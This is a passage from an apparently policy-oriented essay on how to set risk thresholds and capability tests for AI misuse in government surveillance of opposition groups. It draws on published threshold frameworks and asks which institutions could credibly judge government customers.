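As a rough calculation for surveillance, suppose 30 governments have access to a model and a motive to use it against their opponents. Each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of ending an organised opposition that would otherwise have survived. The chance of at least one such success in a year is then about 3 per cent, or 30 times the cap of 0.1 per cent. To meet the cap, safeguards would have to stop about 97 per cent of the attempts. If each attempt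 had only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, stopping two-thirds of them would be enough. No study of surveillance and regime survival is precise enough to show which of those two success rates is more realistic.

Campos and colleagues would turn such a calculation into two measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. For surveillance, the measure of danger might be the share of anonymous accounts that a model links to the right person, and the measure of safeguards might be the share of forbidden requests that a classifier stops. They suggest asking experts which test results correspond to a given rise in risk. A company that could not make its safeguards good enough would have to pause development.

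Anterola and colleagues have tried to derive thresholds for cyber and biological misuse. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then compare the result with and without AI. They produced figures for cyberattacks, though they chose many inputs by judgement. They found the evidence on biology too thin to set a threshold. They did not model political harm, and they mention concentration of power only as something that automated AI research could make worse. Surveillance harm has no agreed unit yet, so a credible estimate of it is probably further off than one for biology.

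Their lowest cyber threshold suggests a way to proceed without such an estimate. A model crosses it when it can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The threshold marks a clear change in what models can do, and it would still make sense if the damage estimates were wrong.

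A similar test for surveillance could give a model the messages of an invented population and ask for a ranked list of the people organising a protest. Because the population is invented, the testers would know the right answers. They would have to fix the number of trials and the computing budget in advance, because two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. The main difficulty is that existing models might already pass. The threshold would then have to depend on accuracy and cost, and whoever set it would have to justify the choice.

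Anterola and colleagues also adjust the expected harm according to who can use the model. They treat access for vetted customers as less dangerous than public access, and the release of a model's weights as potentially more dangerous. They estimate that keeping the extra cyber harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. For surveillance, vetting might not reduce exposure much, because a government ministry is the sort of customer that would pass.

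### Who could judge a government

The experts surveyed by Saeri et al. assigned high responsibility for most AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. Campos et al. and Koessler et al. also think that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Leaving that decision to regulators works for pathogens, because the regulator wants to stop the people who would misuse the model. But when a government uses the model for surveillance, its regulator may have to answer to the people it is judging.

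The government of the developer's home country could assess foreign customers, but it would have reasons to be lenient with its allies and could not be neutral about its own police and intelligence agencies. The developer knows the most about how customers use its model, but it loses money if it reports them. UN officials assessed Xinjiang, but member states voted against debating the result.

An international body that depends on agreement between governments may leave out surveillance. An academic in Beijing and another at Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's work on AI safety, and Chinese state telecoms companies contributed. The work's five areas of risk range from fraud to human extinction, but none is state surveillance, and it excludes military uses.

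Dividing the judgement among several bodies would make each part easier to defend. Independent testers could measure what a model can do. A research institute such as V-Dem could use criteria published beforehand to assess whether elections, courts and the press still work in a customer's country and whether people can still emigrate. A regulator, or the developer if there is no regulator, would decide in advance how to respond to each combination of model capability and country conditions, so nobody would have to make the whole decision while a customer waited for an answer. An institute can establish that a newspaper has closed even if the government doesn't cooperate, but it would need the developer's records to find out whether a model contributed.

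Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. A developer that added a surveillance level would therefore take on a legal risk that its competitors could avoid by leaving surveillance out. Few developers are likely to add one unless a regulator requires all of them to.
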